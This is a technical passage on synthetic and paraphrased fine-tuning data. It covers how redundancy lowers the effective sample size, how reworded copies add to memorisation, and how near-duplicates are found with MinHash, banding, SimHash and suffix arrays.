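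Synthetic examples may also stop being useful sooner than human ones. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) compares the two for text classification in several languages. Both worked about equally well up to 100 examples. Beyond that, human examples kept improving the classifier while the gains from synthetic ones levelled off. With 400 examples, classifiers trained on human data outperformed those trained on synthetic data by up to 10% in languages with little or moderate training data and by up to 5% in the others. Repetition among the later synthetic examples is one possible cause.

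The overall synthetic share can also hide an imbalance between labels. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (2024), a survey, warns that if only one class contains synthetic examples, a model may learn to tell machine-written text from human text instead of learning the task. The running example avoids this problem because each label is 80% synthetic. If people had written the 4,000 synthetic "answer" requests instead, only 40% of the set would be synthetic. But a rule that refused all machine-written requests and answered the rest would then match 9,000 of the 10,000 labels, making it a stronger shortcut than sentence form.

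### Paraphrases in place of new questions

The experiments on share do not show how much redundancy matters by itself. Zhu and colleagues tested this by varying the number of paraphrases in fully synthetic sets, each fixed at about 32,000 examples. A model wrote varied questions about each long text. The researchers then replaced some of these questions with rewordings of others, producing seven sets that ranged from the most repetitive to the most varied. They measured variety as the share of five-word sequences in the text that were distinct.

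In the main experiment, the more varied sets gave a lower test loss, though even the most varied set did worse than human data. But when the researchers changed the number of questions per text, the smallest model got worse as variety increased, and the 1-billion-parameter model improved and then got worse. They suggest that small models struggle with long texts and that varied questions make the task harder still. When they added synthetic questions to a small human set, the less varied ones helped more, especially for the 1-billion-parameter model.

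Increasing variety can also move synthetic examples further from the data the model will handle. For the story task, Zhu and colleagues increased variety by giving the generating model more topics. This lowered the test loss, but models trained on the human stories still did better, even when the synthetic sets were more varied. They measured the gap between synthetic and real data with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It was about 0.01 or less for the questions, but 2.5 for the least varied stories and 3.0 for the most varied. A developer who asks only for more variety may get examples that no longer resemble real requests.

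The paraphrases in this study had a narrow range of sentence patterns. The prompt for them included five sample rewordings of one question, four of which began with "What". However, every item was a question whose answer depended on the text it asked about, so the opening word was a poor predictor of the answer. The experiment therefore measures what a model loses when rewordings replace new questions, but doesn't test whether a model can learn a shortcut from rewordings.

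### Variations compared with exact copies

If paraphrases add nothing beyond repetition, exact copies should work about as well. Chen, Tang and Sleeman (2026) compared the two in *Augmenting Datasets for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models Using Semantic Variations*, using questions about the possible collapse of a major Atlantic ocean current. They used GPT-4 to expand 399 expert-checked question-answer pairs to 7,980, or 20 versions of each. The synthetic part of the running example has almost exactly the same number of seeds and versions. Llama 3 8B gave somewhat better answers after training on part of this expanded set, but the before-and-after comparison doesn't separate the effect of the variations from the effect of fine-tuning.

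A second experiment did more to isolate them. The researchers took 100 training questions and expanded each into 30 versions, giving 3,000 examples. They made five such sets. Three contained variations with low, medium or high similarity to the original question, one contained exact copies, and one contained unrelated questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

On 50 unseen questions, the models trained on medium- and high-similarity variations did best and were the most consistent. Low-similarity variations and exact copies led to more very poor answers, and the quiz questions gave the worst results. The model trained on copies also showed signs of overfitting, as its validation loss began to rise early in training and didn't come back down. But on a larger test that included reworded questions, it did not do much worse than the model trained on high-similarity variations, which surprised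 the researchers.

Thirty copies of each question amount to about 30 passes through the same 100 questions. The small gap is less surprising given the earlier finding that training on a small set many times can beat training once on a much larger one. The score is also a weak measure, because a model rates how similar each answer is to the reference answer, and a fluent answer with a wrong fact can still score well. The better results from variations may not come from wording alone, because Chen, Tang and Sleeman intended the variations to cover more of the subject than simple paraphrases would.

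### One generating model or several

Another way to add variety is to generate examples with several models. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, started with Dolly, which has about 15,000 prompts with human-written responses. They replaced the responses with ones from either a single Llama 3.1 model or a mix of four models by different developers. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on each version and on the original human responses.

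The researchers measured the perplexity of each model's output to see how narrow the output had become. Perplexity is low when a text is easy to predict. The table gives the average perplexity of outputs from the smaller model's versions, computed using that model before fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Perplexity of the output |
|---|---|
| None | 1.30 |
| Responses from one model | 1.26 |
| Responses from four models | 1.38 |
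| Human responses | 2.68 |

Training on one model's responses made the output slightly more predictable, while training on four models' responses made it less predictable. Neither had nearly as large an effect as training on human responses. The versions trained on four models' responses also predicted new human-written text better than those trained on one model's.

The effect on refusals was less consistent. Schaffelder and Gatt gave the fine-tuned models harmful requests combined with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Another Llama model rated the quality and harmfulness of each response, and those that scored at least 4 out of 5 on both were counted as the most dangerous. For the smaller model, the version trained on a single source produced 36.3% of these, compared with the 25% expected if all four versions had produced equal shares. For the larger model,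 mixing sources became riskier as the generating models got bigger. The researchers suggest that several large models may teach conflicting ideas of what to refuse.

Human responses also weakened refusals, although the resulting harmful answers were often of low quality. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that mixing generators changes the style and safety training behind the responses as well as their variety. The prompts were the same in every version, so the study doesn't measure the effect of repeated wording in prompts.

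Which models generate the text matters, as well as how many. Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, trained a small Qwen2.5 model on text that four models had written without any prompt. Its own text helped most, followed by text from a larger Qwen2.5 model. Text from the newer and stronger Qwen3-8B helped less, and text from a Llama model often did harm. A small Llama model gained no advantage from Qwen's text.

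A single Llama source narrowed the output of Schaffelder and Gatt's Llama models the most, although by that ranking it should have suited them well. Both results can be right because Alemohammad and colleagues measured benchmark scores, which can improve while a model's output becomes less varied.

### Overfitting to a uniform format

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a similar split between benchmark scores and other abilities in an earlier study, *Unveiling the Flaws*. They continued pre-training a 2-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, 2% of which were question-answer pairs written by GPT-4. These pairs had a uniform layout, and words such as "question" and "answer" appeared unusually often. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 25.5 to 32.7.

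The researchers then took the model from before this extra training and the model from after it, and fine-tuned both on the same instructions. The later model was worse at following complex instructions. On FollowBench, a test with several conditions per instruction, it met every condition for 24.0% of instructions, compared with 27.6% for the earlier model. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, the drop was only from 5.45 to 5.39. Chen, Zhang and colleagues call the decline severe and attribute it to overfitting to the format of the synthetic pairs.

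That explanation is plausible, but the earlier model had no extra training, so 300 billion tokens of natural text might also have made it worse at following instructions. The researchers trained models with and without the synthetic pairs on 40 billion tokens, but compared them only on benchmarks, where the pairs helped. They also tried to undo the damage by training the model to give the synthetic pairs less probability. Its FollowBench score recovered to 27.9%, which supports the explanation better. Its MT-Bench score also rose to 5.85, well above where it started, so this training may have done more than remove the format.

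The synthetic pairs were only 2% of the data, but they may have made up much of the text that looked like a user's question followed by a reply, since most of the rest was web pages, books, research papers and code. As with Tülu 3's questions about inventions, their share of similar-looking text may matter more than their share of the whole.

### Similar examples in the same prompt

Paraphrases can also affect training when they appear together in a single prompt. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning in which each training prompt contains up to five solved examples before the item the model has to solve. They trained four models on translation, and also tested the method on writing database queries and turning sentences into structured commands. They compared solved examples chosen at random with examples chosen for their similarity to the item.

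Models trained only with similar examples tended to do worse on new items that had no close match in the prompt. They were also somewhat more likely to copy answers from the solved examples, which Malu and colleagues tested by shuffling the answers among those examples and checking whether the model repeated one that belonged to an unrelated example. Models trained with random examples stopped making good use of a close match when they had one. Database queries were a partial exception, because so few examples were available that the "similar" ones were often not very similar.

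Mixing the two kinds of example largely solved both problems. Some prompts in the mixture also contained a paraphrase of the item with its correct answer, and without these paraphrases the models did worse when a close match was available. Paraphrases therefore helped as long as the model also trained on prompts where copying a neighbour's answer would fail.

Ordinary fine-tuning usually presents the members of a paraphrase cluster separately, so a model can't copy an answer from one to another in this way. The result is still relevant to the running example, because harmless commands teach the model not to refuse every command, much as unrelated examples teach a model not to rely on copying.

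### Sorting the results by what each experiment varied

Many of the apparent disagreements arise because the experiments changed different things.

| What varied | Experiment | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Share | Ashok and May, 0% to 100% synthetic | Small losses up to about 90%, then a sharp drop |
| Share | Zhu and colleagues, synthetic examples replacing human ones | Higher test loss from 10% |
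| Redundancy | Zhu and colleagues, paraphrases replacing new questions | Usually higher test loss, with exceptions in small models |
| Redundancy | Chen, Tang and Sleeman, copies compared with variations | Copies somewhat worse |
| Link between wording and answer | Zhang and Pavlick, random compared with biased synthetic pairs | Little extra harm from random pairs, near-zero accuracy on critical items from biased ones |

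The biased and random sets were the same size and entirely synthetic, and the same model generated both. They differed in the link between overlap and label, and that difference did more damage than any change in share or redundancy in the other experiments. The measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but the result fits the argument that repetition becomes a shortcut only when the wording correlates with the answer.

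None of these experiments combined heavy rewording with a link between sentence form and label as strong as the one in the running example, where form matches the label for 82% of requests. Four training sets of equal size could test this combination. Two would contain 20 rewordings of each seed, and two would contain one. Within each pair, sentence form would predict the label in one set and be unrelated to it in the other. If the mechanism is right, heavy rewording should reduce accuracy on harmless commands and harmful questions much more when form predicts the label than when it doesn't.

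## Estimating how many distinct examples a set contains

The synthetic part of the running example contains 8,000 requests, made by rewording each of 400 seeds 20 times. The 20 rewordings of a seed are worth fewer than 20 independent examples because they all ask for the same thing and have the same label. They are still worth more than one, because each rewording links the label to some words that the others lack, and the model can learn from this which changes of wording don't matter. The effective sample size of a redundant set is the number of independent examples that would provide as much training signal.

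### Comparing examples by their gradients

An example's gradient has one number per weight and describes how training on that example would change the model. If two examples' gradients point in nearly the same direction, their cosine similarity is close to 1, and training on the second example mostly repeats the change from the first. The cosine similarity is 0 when the two changes are unrelated and negative when they conflict.

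The similarity depends on the model as well as the texts. A weak model may learn separate things from the question about resetting a router password and its rewording about a Wi-Fi box, because the two share no words. A model that represents both as the same request should change similarly after training on either one.

In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on 1,000 educational web pages. They altered each page in several ways: swapping about 5% of the characters, dropping about 5% of the words, capitalising every other character, and translating the page into Chinese, French or German. They then compared the gradient of each altered page with that of its original, in models of different sizes and at different stages of training. They used pairs of unrelated English pages as a baseline.

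In the weaker models, several kinds of altered page were no more similar to their originals than unrelated English pages were to each other. The gradients mostly reflected surface features such as language and capitalisation. In more capable models, the altered pages were consistently more similar to their originals than the unrelated pages were to each other. The same shift happened during training, and larger models reached it in fewer steps.

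The test didn't include same-language paraphrases, which are the usual problem in fine-tuning sets. But translations share even fewer words with the original than most paraphrases do, so a model that treats a text and its translation alike will probably do the same with a text and its paraphrase.

### From similarity to a count

Kazdan and colleagues turn gradient similarity into an effective sample size with a formula that needs three quantities:

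- *n* is the number of examples.
- *K* is the number of distinct meanings, which the formula assumes are equally common.
- ρ (rho) is the average similarity between the gradients of two examples with the same meaning, after subtracting the average gradient of the whole set from each.

The derivation is based on how much the examples' individual quirks cancel out when training averages their gradients. Let σ² be the average squared length of a gradient after the subtraction. For *n* independent examples, the average of these gradients has an expected squared length of σ²/*n*. In a set with clusters, it shrinks more slowly as *n* grows, because members of a cluster share some of their quirks.

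To find the squared length of the average, multiply every gradient by every gradient, add up the products and divide by *n*². Each of the *n* products of a gradient with itself averages σ². The other *n*(*n* − 1) products each involve two different examples. These have the same meaning with probability 1/*K*, in which case their product averages ρσ². Otherwise it averages zero. The total is

(1/*n*²) × [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²/*K*] = (σ²/*n*) × [1 + ρ(*n* − 1)/*K*]

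Setting this equal to σ²/n_eff, the value for n_eff independent examples, gives

n_eff = *n* / (1 + ρ(*n* − 1)/*K*)

For the synthetic part of the running example, *n* is 8,000 and *K* is 400. The formula applies when each example's meaning is drawn at random, so some seeds would have more than 20 rewordings and others fewer. The running example has exactly 20 per seed, which makes it slightly more varied. Each example therefore has 19 others in its cluster, and the denominator becomes 1 + 19ρ.

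| ρ | n_eff with random draws | n_eff with exactly 20 per seed | Worth of one cluster of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 2,667 | 2,759 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 727 | 762 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 381 | 400 | 1 |

Even at a modest similarity of ρ = 0.1, the 8,000 requests are equivalent to only about a third as many distinct examples.

As *n* grows, n_eff approaches a ceiling of *K*/ρ, which is 800 when ρ is 0.5. If the developer generated 100 rewordings per seed instead of 20, the set would grow by 32,000 requests, but n_eff would rise only from 727 to 784. Doubling the seeds and keeping 20 rewordings of each would add 8,000 requests and raise n_eff to 1,455.

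The effective size of the whole set can be smaller than the sum of the effective sizes of its human and synthetic parts. Suppose all 2,000 human requests are independent and every request has equal weight in training. At ρ = 0.5, the whole set of 10,000 has an effective size of about 1,163, which is less than that of the human requests alone. This is because the clusters supply 80% of the average gradient, and their shared quirks don't average out well. With less weight on each rewording, the whole set could have an effective size of up to 2,762.

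### Estimating *K* and ρ

A developer who kept records of the generation pipeline can use the number of seeds as a first estimate of *K*. This estimate will be too high if some seeds ask for the same thing or if a few produced most of the examples. For uneven clusters, Kazdan and colleagues replace *K* with 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each meaning's share of the examples. If 20 of the 400 seeds had produced half of the synthetic requests, and the other 380 had produced equal shares of the rest, this effective *K* would be 76.

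Without records, the developer can estimate *K*, the number of distinct examples, by embedding a random sample of *N* examples and finding each one's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the sample. The average similarity lies between the typical value for unrelated examples and the typical value for rewordings. How far it lies from the first value to the second, as a fraction, gives *q*, the share of examples with a rewording in the sample. *K* is then about (*N* − 1)/(−ln(1 − *q*)).

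Suppose a sample of 401 requests has an average nearest-neighbour similarity of 0.79, and the typical similarity is 0.60 for unrelated requests and 0.90 for rewordings. Then *q* is 0.19/0.30, or 0.63, and *K* is about 400. Kazdan and colleagues used this method to predict the loss of models they had trained. Their average error was 0.90%, compared with 0.77% when they used the true *K*. But their duplicates were exact copies, with a known similarity of 1. For paraphrases, the developer has to estimate the typical similarity from pairs known to be paraphrases, and an error in that value makes the estimate of *K* wrong too.

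To estimate ρ, the developer can calculate gradients for the examples in a sample of clusters, using the model that is about to be fine-tuned, and subtract the average gradient from each. The average cosine similarity between members of the same cluster then estimates ρ. Full gradients have billions of numbers, but random projection can shorten them while roughly preserving their similarities. In *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, Jiao and Xiong (2026) shortened theirs to 8,192 numbers.

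### The cost of limited variety in pre-training

Kazdan and colleagues also measured how crowded large collections become. They embedded about 190 million web pages from an already deduplicated collection, then found each page's nearest neighbour in random subsets of 10,000 to 100 million pages. The average gap between neighbours shrank along a power law as the subset grew to about 10 million pages, then shrank much faster. In a fully synthetic collection of 44 million documents, the faster shrinking began at about a tenth of that subset size. Most fine-tuning sets are far too small for this effect, so crowding in them is more likely to come from the pipeline than from their size.

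To measure the effect of redundancy, they trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch. They sampled each model's training documents at random, with replacement, from a pool of between 100,000 and 100 million unique documents. The smallest models did about as well with small pools as with an almost unlimited supply. With larger models, small pools increasingly raised the loss above what it would have been with unlimited data. A developer who tested a repetitive dataset only on a small model could therefore underestimate how much it would harm a large one.

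These runs are weaker evidence about paraphrases. Models this small don't reliably recognise semantic duplicates, so Kazdan and colleagues used exact repeats as a stand-in, which they describe as a worst case. The larger models also trained on more documents, so each document appeared more often in their training. The researchers found that the number of repeats didn't fully explain the losses, and they suggest that growing sensitivity to meaning explains the rest. That explanation can't apply to exact repeats, because two identical copies have the same gradient in a model of any size.

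### Why fine-tuning may differ

The formula assumes that examples with different meanings have unrelated gradients. This is less plausible in the running example than in pre-training, because the model predicts one of only two labels. The 3,600 harmful synthetic commands come from 180 seeds, but they all strengthen the link between commands and refusal. Their gradients share a component across clusters, which the formula leaves out. A set can therefore have a large effective sample size and still teach a shortcut based on sentence form.

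Fine-tuning also starts from a model that already represents meaning fairly well, so ρ may be high from the beginning. It will change during training because the gradients change as the model learns. Once the model is confident about a cluster's label, further rewordings from that cluster produce small gradients and change the model little.

A larger effective sample size doesn't guarantee a better model. Kopiczko and colleagues got better results from many passes through a small set than from one pass through a much larger set, even though the formula would give the larger set a higher effective sample size. The formula measures how much independent information the examples contain, but the result of fine-tuning also depends on how thoroughly the model learns them.

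### Judging examples as a group

Many developers select synthetic data by scoring each example separately. Twenty rewordings of an excellent example would all score well, although the last few would add little. Jiao and Xiong tested how much this matters by building groups of synthetic texts with nearly equal average scores but different mixtures of topics. They scored each example by the change in a model's loss on a set of reference questions after one training step on that example. They then trained on each group all at once and found that the change in loss varied much more between groups than the average scores did.

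Choosing groups by their joint effect also produced a better model. On three free-form answer tests, a 400-million-parameter model improved by 16.9%, compared with 6.3% when the researchers chose groups by individual scores and 4.7% when they chose at random. The three methods did about equally well on multiple-choice tests. About 70% of the 16.9% gain came from a single test, SQuAD, and the advantage over random choice almost disappeared when the groups were twice as large. The result is a good reason to check for overlap between examples, though it doesn't reliably show how large the benefit would be.

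In a second experiment, closer to the running example, Jiao and Xiong built pools of 716,800 synthetic texts with 1, 10 or 50 rewordings of each source document. With 1 or 10 rewordings, selection methods that penalised overlap did better on free-form tests than methods that scored texts separately. With 50, one of the methods that penalised overlap beat random selection only after the researchers roughly tripled the weight of its penalty.

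Jiao and Xiong also used the Vendi score, a measure of variety that doesn't need clusters to be identified first. It uses the similarity between every pair of examples to calculate how evenly the examples spread over independent directions. The score ranges from 1, when all the examples are identical, to the number of examples, when none are similar. It usually relies on embeddings, but *Prismatic Synthesis* (2025) applies it to gradients from a small model, a version called G-Vendi. *Spokes* (2026) uses G-Vendi to choose varied pre-training data.

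The Vendi score and n_eff can differ widely for the same set. If gradients in the synthetic part had a similarity of 0.5 within clusters and 0 between them, G-Vendi would be about 3,200 and n_eff would be 762, because G-Vendi gives more weight to the small differences between rewordings. A Vendi score based on embeddings also can't exceed the number of embedding dimensions, which was 768 for Jiao and Xiong. The Vendi score is therefore more useful for comparing sets of similar size than for counting examples.

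### Memorisation across altered copies

Reworded copies of a passage can also add to a model's memorisation of it. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 books. They inserted ten versions of an invented 100-token passage into each book, one original and nine copies with some tokens replaced. They tested how well an attacker could use the model's loss to distinguish these passages from similar ones the model hadn't seen. The score is the probability that the attack ranks a passage from the training data above an unseen one, so 0.5 means guessing.

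| Versions of the passage in the training data | Detection score |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Ten versions, 4 tokens replaced in each altered copy | 0.87 |
| Ten versions, 16 tokens replaced | 0.78 |
| Ten versions, 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| One copy | 0.59 |

Replacing 4 tokens in each altered copy barely reduced detection. A filter that removes only exact copies would keep all ten versions, and the model would memorise the passage almost as well as before.

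*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) calculates how many exact copies an altered copy is worth. With 10 of 100 tokens replaced, an altered copy was worth 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy in the two models for which the paper gives figures. With 50 replaced, it was worth 0.13 to 0.19.

Paraphrases were worth less than lightly edited copies. A paraphrase by Llama-3-8B was worth 0.13 of an exact copy, one by Mistral-7B 0.21 and one by GPT-4o 0.34. The paraphrases shared an average of about 8, 16 and 29 four-token sequences with the original, respectively, which gives the same order. At these rates, an original plus 19 paraphrases would be worth about 7.5 exact copies if GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases (1 + 19 × 0.34) and about 3.5 if Llama did. The rates may not apply exactly to fine-tuning sets, where most requests are shorter than 100 tokens.

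Shared words seem to matter more than shared meaning here. Copies with 15 tokens replaced at random, which badly distorted their meaning, were worth 0.43 of an exact copy, more than any of the paraphrases. When 10 tokens were replaced, choosing plausible words instead of random ones raised the value only from 0.54 to 0.65.

This result is compatible with the finding that capable models learn similar things from texts with the same meaning, because the detection test measures how well a model has memorized one exact passage, and a paraphrase with different words trains it less to predict that passage. The models were also small, with at most 2.7 billion parameters, and Shilov and colleagues note that meaning may play a different role in larger models trained from scratch. A low value in this test doesn't mean that ρ is low, because a model could learn the same thing from each of 20 paraphrases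 while memorizing little of any one wording.

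## Finding near-duplicates that share words

Lightly edited copies add more to memorisation than free paraphrases do. They are also the easiest repeats to find, because a program can detect them by comparing words. The developer first chooses which parts of each example to compare and strips out differences that don't matter. The developer then looks for exact copies, and after that for texts that share most of their word sequences.

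### Choosing the fields and normalising the text

For ordinary instruction data, the exact-copy detector in CuratorKIT, the library by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, counts two examples as copies only if both the request and the response match. This suits a developer who wants to delete only fully redundant examples, but it doesn't flag a request that appears twice with different responses.

Joining the fields can also create false matches. Suppose two unrelated ten-word requests receive the same 40-word refusal. The refusal contains 38 three-word sequences, and each request contains 8 of its own. The two examples therefore share 38 of their 54 distinct sequences, or about 70%. An audit of repeated phrasing should compare requests only with requests and responses only with responses. In the running example, comparing requests alone also finds any request that appears under both labels.

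Normalisation removes trivial differences between texts before they are compared. Broder (1997), in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, reduced each document to a standard form, so that texts differing only in details such as punctuation, capitalisation or formatting became identical. *UltraData-Code* (2026), which describes a large code dataset, lowercases the text, removes accents and standardises the spacing.

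The developer should use the normalised text only for comparison and train on the original. Lowercasing, for example, turns "US" into "us", and formatting can be a signal that a model learns, as LaTeX was in Tülu 3.

### Grouping exact copies

A hash function turns a text into a short code, and identical texts always get the same code. CuratorKIT uses SHA-256, which has a negligible chance of giving two different texts the same code. The program calculates one code per example and groups examples with matching codes, so it never has to compare texts in pairs. The developer should record the size of each group before removing anything, because the number of copies affects how strongly training reinforces them.

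Exact matching misses some repetition. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a test on 13,197 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Exact matching caught 5.81%, and a search for prompts sharing at least 90% of their three-word sequences caught 31.32%. The larger figure measures shared wording, so it may include prompts that differ in one important word.

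### Measuring overlap

Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct word sequences two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. For example, the seed "How do I reset the password on my home router?" could be reworded by changing "do" to "can". Each version has ten words and so eight three-word sequences. The change alters two of the eight, so the versions share six of ten distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.6.

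Broder pointed out that longer sequences are more sensitive to word order but also to small edits, because one changed word can affect every sequence that contains it. For the router pair, similarity is 0.82 with single words, 0.6 with three-word sequences and 0.5 with five-word sequences. Many programs use sequences of characters instead. With three-character sequences, including spaces, the pair scores 0.81.

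Text length matters even more. Replacing one word in the middle of a 500-word document changes three of its 498 three-word sequences and gives a similarity of 0.99. The same edit in a ten-word request gives 0.45. A text needs at least 39 words to stay at 0.85 or above after such an edit, so a threshold that works well for web pages can miss nearly every edited copy of a short request.

Very short texts need a separate rule. A two-word request contains no three-word sequences, and a program that represents each such request as an empty set would treat them all as identical. *UltraData-Code* builds five-token sequences only for records with at least five tokens.

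### MinHash signatures

The running example's 10,000 requests form about 50 million pairs, few enough for an ordinary computer to compare directly. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the set's size, and a million examples form about 500 billion. MinHash, which comes from Broder's paper, replaces each text with a short signature that is much quicker to compare. The usual version works like this:

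1. Apply a hash function to every sequence in the text, turning each into an effectively random number.
2. Keep only the smallest number.
3. Repeat with other hash functions, for example 128 in total, and store the 128 smallest numbers in order as the signature.

The share of positions at which two signatures agree estimates the Jaccard similarity of their texts. Each distinct sequence in the two texts combined is equally likely to receive the smallest number from a given hash function. The signatures agree at that function's position if the sequence with the smallest number occurs in both texts, and differ if it occurs in only one. The probability of agreement is therefore the number of shared sequences divided by the total number of distinct sequences, which is the Jaccard similarity.

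Broder's version kept the several smallest numbers from a single random ordering, and the same reasoning applies. He considered 100 samples reasonable in practice and 200 more than enough. With 128 samples, the estimate for a pair whose true similarity is 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.035, so pairs close to a threshold can fall on the wrong side of it.

### Banding

Signatures make each comparison fast, but a large set still has too many pairs to compare. Banding, a form of locality-sensitive hashing, avoids most of the comparisons. The program cuts each signature into *b* bands of *r* numbers, called rows, and compares two texts only if their signatures match exactly in at least one band.

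Let *s* be the Jaccard similarity of two texts. The probability that they pass follows in four steps:

- One row agrees with probability *s*.
- All *r* rows of a band agree with probability *s*^*r*, so the band fails to match with probability 1 − *s*^*r*.
- All *b* bands fail to match with probability (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.
- At least one band matches with probability 1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.

With 16 bands of 8 rows, the program catches a pair with a similarity of 0.8 about 95% of the time. It catches a pair at 0.5 about 6% of the time and a pair at 0.3 about 0.1% of the time. The probability rises most steeply at a similarity of around (1/*b*)^(1/*r*), which is 0.71 here.

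Published pipelines use very different numbers of bands and rows. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses 14 bands of 8 rows on multilingual pre-training data, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) uses 8 bands of 8 on Polish texts from before 1918. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) uses 450 bands of 20, which takes 9,000 hash functions. The table applies the formula to these settings and to two others with 128 hash functions.

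| Setting | Caught at 0.5 | At 0.6 | At 0.8 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bands of 4 rows | 87% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 16 bands of 8 rows | 6% | 24% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 14 bands of 8 rows (*Mix, MinHash, and Match*) | 5% | 21% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 8 bands of 8 rows (*Wieszcz-XIX*) | 3% | 13% | 77% | 99% |
| 17 bands of 15 rows (*UltraData-Code*) | 0.05% | 0.8% | 46% | 98% |
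| 450 bands of 20 rows (Lee and colleagues) | 0.04% | 1.6% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

*Wieszcz-XIX* treats texts as duplicates if their similarity is at least 0.8, but its bands miss about 23% of pairs at exactly 0.8. The detection rates in the table row for *UltraData-Code* apply when one matching band is enough, but the pipeline requires two or three for some file types, which lowers them further. Most of these settings would miss the "How do I" and "How can I" pair, which has a similarity of 0.6. Finding lightly edited short requests requires bands with few rows, which also produce more unrelated pairs to check.

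### Checking and grouping the candidates

A matching band only makes a pair a candidate. Lee and colleagues calculated the actual Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair and, if it was above 0.8, the edit similarity. To get edit similarity, they divided the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other by the length of the longer text, then subtracted the result from 1. They counted a pair as duplicates if its edit similarity also exceeded 0.8.

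The program then groups the duplicates. Lee and colleagues, like *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, put two texts in the same group if a chain of duplicate pairs connects them. A chain can join texts that aren't alike. Broder observed that consecutive versions of a paper may be roughly the same while version 100 is far from version 1. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) avoided this problem when they filtered synthetic examples in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*. They kept a set in which no two examples were too similar, and removed an example only if it was too similar to one they kept. If five examples form a chain and each is similar only to its neighbours, this method keeps two or three of them, while keeping one example per group would keep only one.

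### Speed and accuracy

*FOLD* (Bore, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared several search methods on 3 million web documents, using a machine with 32 processor cores. Comparing the MinHash signatures of all pairs took five days. IBM's pipeline, which uses banding, took two hours and found 92% of the pairs with a similarity of at least 0.7. An alternative that looks up documents by their rarest sequences took nine hours and found 82% of them.

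FOLD itself is for collections that keep growing. It stores documents in a graph that links similar ones, so it has to compare a new document with only a few others. At 30 million documents, it found 94% to 97% of the duplicates that the IBM pipeline found, at up to eight times the speed. Comparing every pair of documents was too slow to repeat at that size, so these percentages don't account for duplicates that both methods missed.

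*LSHBloom* (2024) reports that ordinary MinHash with banding and its own compact version had the best balance of precision and recall among the methods tested. The compact version gave nearly identical results with a fraction of the disk space, which matters for pre-training collections. For a fine-tuning set of 10,000 short requests, comparing every pair directly is simpler and finds every pair above the similarity threshold.

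### What Lee and colleagues measured

Lee and colleagues made deduplication a standard concern in language-model training by measuring the amount of repetition and its effects. They found that near-duplicates made up 3.04% of the training examples in C4 (web text), 13.63% in RealNews (news articles), and 0.39% in a set of Wikipedia pages. One C4 cluster contained 250,933 examples, even though the dataset's creators had already removed repeated paragraphs.

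The researchers then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions. They had each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt and measured how much of the output was in passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. After one pass through the data, these passages made up 1.93% of the output from the model trained on the original and 0.19% from the model trained on the version without near-duplicates. Deduplication didn't make the models worse at predicting new text, and sometimes made them better.

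This is good evidence that removing near-duplicates from pre-training data reduces verbatim copying, but Lee and colleagues didn't test whether it makes a fine-tuned model less sensitive to wording. They also found that 4.6% of C4's validation examples, which developers use to check a model during training, had a near-duplicate in the training data. A developer should run the same search between the training and test sets, because overlap inflates test scores.

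### Other ways to compare words

**SimHash** also gives each text a short signature. It hashes every sequence in the text to a string of, say, 64 bits. At each bit position, it adds 1 for every hash with a 1 there and subtracts 1 for every hash with a 0, then stores a 1 if the total is positive and a 0 otherwise. Texts that share many sequences tend to get signatures that differ in few bits. The number of differing bits is the Hamming distance, which course notes from Princeton University mention as a way to compare document signatures.

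On average, the share of bits that differ is about equal to the angle between the two texts' vectors of sequence counts, divided by 180 degrees. The "How do I" and "How can I" requests share six of eight three-word sequences, so the angle is about 41 degrees and about 15 of 64 bits should differ. A limit of a few bits, which suits long documents, would miss this pair.

**Suffix arrays** find long passages that two texts share, even if the rest is different. Lee and colleagues joined all the texts into one long sequence and sorted every position in it alphabetically by the text that starts there, which puts repeated passages next to each other. In "banana", the first three sorted endings are "a", "ana" and "anana". "Ana" and "anana" are adjacent because both start with "ana", which occurs twice in the word. One pass through the sorted list finds every repeat above a chosen length.

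They set the minimum at 50 tokens. They had found no false positives when they inspected matches of 25 tokens, and doubled that length to be safe. But in a collection of single news sentences, 90% of the examples were shorter than 50 tokens, so they could never match, even if they were identical. Suffix arrays are of little use for short requests like the running example, but they work well for boilerplate in long responses, such as a repeated disclaimer. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) used a similar length-based rule, with sequences of 20 tokens, to deduplicate five merged instruction datasets.

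**Containment**, also from Broder, is the share of one text's sequences that appear in another. It catches a short text inside a long one, which Jaccard similarity misses. A ten-word request pasted into a 100-word prompt has a containment of 1 but a Jaccard similarity of 0.08. After *Wieszcz-XIX* removed near-duplicates, a containment check found that 180 of 2,944 documents, about 6%, still had at least half their content in the training data.

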